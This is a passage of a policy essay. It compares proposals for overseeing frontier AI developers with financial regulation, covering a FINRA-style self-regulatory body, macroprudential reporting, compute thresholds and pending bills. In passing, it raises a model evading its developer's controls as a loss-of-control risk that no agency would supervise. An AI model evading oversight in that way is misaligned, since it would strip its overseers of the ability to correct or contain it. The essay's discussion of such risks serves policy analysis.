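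The Financial Stability Oversight Council cannot easily fill this gap. It can designate a company only if at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets is financial, so a general AI developer wouldn't qualify, even if many banks depended on it. The Office of Financial Research could collect data from the banks but would face the same difficulty with Tern.

Finally, a hospital adopts the model. If a manufacturer builds it into a product that detects tumours on scans, the FDA reviews that product. But a doctor may paste a patient's notes into Tern's ordinary assistant and ask for a diagnosis. If Tern has never marketed the assistant for medicine, the FDA may have no device to review. A 2016 law also exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can check the basis for its recommendations. Medical boards and malpractice courts still hold the doctor responsible, but they don't test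 the model.

The bank and the hospital might also be using a different model within a month. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve planned changes to a device in advance. This suits a manufacturer that controls its own software, but it is less useful when the change comes from a supplier that no health regulator oversees.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

Several proposals would have one body oversee the underlying model. Thomas, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), proposed a self-regulatory organization like FINRA. Frontier developers would have to join and fund it, and it would write binding safety rules that a federal agency could change or reject. The main reason is that developers who spend longer on testing release their models later and lose customers, so each has an incentive to cut corners unless its rivals face the same rules. An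 antitrust exemption would let them agree on such rules.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea in July and wanted the body running by the end of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a version that would answer to the SEC. Thomas doubts the SEC is the right supervisor because, despite its long experience with such organizations, it cannot judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. In April he wanted a new agency, but by July he preferred to build one from CAISI's testing staff.

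Thomas's design is meant to keep the industry from controlling its own regulator. Outside governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as FINRA's 12 public governors outnumber its 10 from the industry. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the organization, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. The organization's staff would test both models meant for release and those meant only for internal use. Minor rule changes could take effect at once, but the supervisor would have a period in which to reverse them.

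The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that self-regulation in the securities industry gave way to more government control. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" while the exchanges led. Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975 after self-regulation fell short. An AI body with the power to keep a product off the market would attract the same demands for government control.

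Under the Constitution, courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say. An appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. But federal review takes time, and speed was one of the main reasons for using a private body.

The Cato Institute proposes creating several small organizations under existing agencies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would define which models the system covers and set minimum tests. The existing agencies would keep the power to punish a company or block its model.

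This plan would use existing expertise, but it would also recreate some of the divisions that caused trouble in finance. The Cato Institute acknowledges that developers might seek out the most lenient organization, and relies on the minimum tests to prevent this. A more basic problem is that the plan counts loss of control over a model among the real risks but assigns no agency to supervise it. A model that evades its developer's controls would not obviously fall to a health regulator, and might not fall to a cybersecurity agency until it broke into another system.

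Thomas's case against an ordinary agency also has a weakness, because the OCC and the FDIC have two advantages of a self-regulatory organization that he says Congress has never given a direct regulator: industry funding and freedom from federal pay scales. Neither, however, pays engineers the $1 million a year that he thinks the work requires. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. It adds that any testing requirement would be effective only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

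In the early 1990s, many dealers on the Nasdaq market, which FINRA's predecessor oversaw, avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. Academics exposed the practice in 1994, and the SEC then required more outsiders in the organization's governance. A dozen AI developers could reach a similar understanding about which tests to leave out, and it might be harder to detect without public prices.

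### Early warnings and lessons from 2008

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal modelled on banking reforms after 2008, addresses dangers that build up across the whole AI industry. Testing one model at a time can miss these dangers, just as a supervisor in 2007 could approve one bank without seeing that many others held the same securities.

The first part of the scheme is a government clearinghouse that would pass reports of dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to people who could act on them. For example, if a developer found that its model could break a widely used type of software, the clearinghouse would warn those who defend that software.

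The second part of the proposal would tighten controls as capabilities grew. Basel III, the current version of the international capital rules, requires more capital for riskier assets. The proposal would use three measures in a similar way: effective computing power at risk, the hours testers have spent attacking a model, and a score for how reliably the model behaves as intended. A simple version might require 1,000 hours of attacks at one level of computing power and 3,000 at three times that level, so a developer could go faster only by testing more.

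The reporting scheme looks more promising than the buffers. Capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, but 3,000 hours of testing may not protect anyone if the tests are the wrong ones. Developers could also improve a score for reliable behaviour without making their systems more reliable, much as investment banks before 2008 used value-at-risk models to report more capital without raising any. A regulator would need legal authority to collect the reports and impose the limits, and no federal body now has that authority over internal use.

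In a working paper for the OECD, Paech argues that regulators should have reporting duties in place before a crisis, power to act on forecasts of harm, and emergency plans. He also argues that activities with the same function and risks should be regulated in the same way, whatever their legal form. This would have helped with money market funds, which functioned like banks but were regulated as mutual funds. The principle gives less guidance on a general-purpose AI model, which may be used for both clerical and medical work.

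His case for planning compares the chaotic failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank. The comparison is fair on legal powers, since the FDIC had long-standing procedures for closing a bank. But officials decided to protect the uninsured depositors over a single weekend, so they improvised much of that rescue too.

### Thresholds that later systems may miss

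Laws for frontier models usually define them by the number of operations used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from, and then by six. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the 10^26 threshold. If a better method later produces an equally capable model with half the training, the total falls to 6 × 10^25 and the law doesn't cover that model. The total also doesn't rise when customers give a finished model more time to reason or run a thousand copies together.

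Thomas accepts that the count measures scale, not capability, and would eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. For now, the count is useful because a developer can calculate it before training begins, while capability tests come later and are easier to dispute.

Definitions based on the type of developer can also leave gaps. The June draft in Congress would have covered only developers with more than $50 million of revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have excluded a laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors but had nothing yet to sell. The three state laws use revenue only to identify large developers, which have extra duties, but they treat harm as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident. A hundred separate attacks that each caused $20 million of damage might not count, even though the total would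 be $2 billion.

US futures law originally covered a list of named commodities, which missed new markets. The broad definition that replaced the list started decades of disputes between the CFTC and the SEC. A broad definition of AI could likewise cover a university or a firm that merely adapts someone else's model.

Rules also become harder to change once firms have built businesses around them. Paech cites the European Union's decision to exempt AI systems in use before its delayed deadlines take effect. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes independent verifiers, supports the FRONTIER Act for this reason. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," he said in a statement on Capitol Releases. The verifiers he promotes would also benefit from that argument, and they too would gain an interest in keeping the system once it existed.

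### Ways to keep a mandate current

| Remedy | Precedent in finance | Version for AI | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions an agency can update | The SEC and CFTC may refine what counts as a swap | Thomas would let the supervisor change the training threshold | Each administration rewrites the boundary |
| Designation of individual firms | The Financial Stability Oversight Council's power over nonbanks | Thomas would cover firms built to avoid the threshold | Officials never use it, or use it against a disfavoured firm |
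| Compulsory data | The Office of Financial Research's repo rule | Developers would disclose how they use AI to build new models | Trade secrets leak, or nobody studies the files |
| Review dates | The CFTC's periodic reauthorization | The June draft's three-year limit on preemption | A useful power lapses |

Data collection is probably the safest place to start, because a mistaken request for data does much less harm than a mistaken ban. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed the disclosure rule in the table. The rule would cover the stage at which Tern's model helps to design its successor. But data alone would not have stopped Archegos, and the cuts at the Office of Financial Research show how easily a government can lose the staff who read the reports.

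The draft SAFE AI Act would go much further, letting CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues conclude in *The strongest AI bills yet* that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. An agency could badly misjudge such a limit, or apply it to one company but not a rival. The MetLife case suggests one safeguard, which is to require the agency to give reasons that a court can review, but it also shows how hard it is to weigh a rare disaster against a certain cost. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

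Political control makes overreach more likely. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so his proposal relies on the private organization's board for independence. But the supervisor he proposes could reject the board's rules and write its own, so a determined administration could still interfere through the supervisor.

Developers can also shape a mandate before it becomes law. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. It would have effectively made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, and would have applied only where 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the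 FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. A narrow threshold can be a reasonable way to spare small firms, but Thomas is right that companies should not set it themselves, because the threshold determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules.

Review dates favour whoever gains from inaction when rules lapse unless Congress renews them. The credit union supervisor lost its power over technology suppliers this way. Congress had granted the power to deal with the year 2000 computer problem, and it expired without a vote. A review that requires Congress to consider changes while the existing rules stay in force would avoid this problem.

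### Where the comparison with finance fails

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, while an AI version might have a dozen members. Thomas thinks the smaller membership would make supervision easier, since no member could go unnoticed among thousands as Bernie Madoff did. It would also make each member harder to discipline. A regulator can expel one broker out of 3,000 with little effect on the market, but the government itself may depend on a developer that it wants to suspend.

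Banks accept close supervision partly because deposit insurance and emergency loans make a charter valuable. An AI developer has no such safety net to lose, so a regulator must rely on being able to deny it customers or computing power. That leverage does little to control a model used only inside the company. Creating a safety net for developers would not address the danger, because reassuring people can stop a bank run but does not make a dangerous model safe.

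Developers may still receive an implicit subsidy. Thomas argues that they will give too little weight to the largest risks because a catastrophe would bankrupt them long before they had paid for the damage. Private insurers are unlikely to cover the rest. Even for nuclear power, he notes, the entire private insurance pool offers policies of only $500 million, and a further tier of coverage is needed above that.

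Financial regulators could also eventually agree on stability as a goal. Paech points out that digital regulation involves political conflicts over privacy, competition and free expression that better coordination cannot remove. This is a good reason to leave oversight of many AI uses with separate agencies, even if one body tests the underlying models.

The last difference is whether harm can be repaired afterwards. Most of FTX's customers eventually got back the dollar value of their claims, and a lender can reconsider a loan that it wrongly refused. Nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered disease in the same way, and a developer that publishes its model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot recall the copies. All three bills would create a power to block a model, but it would do little good if officials could use it only after such a release or such harm.
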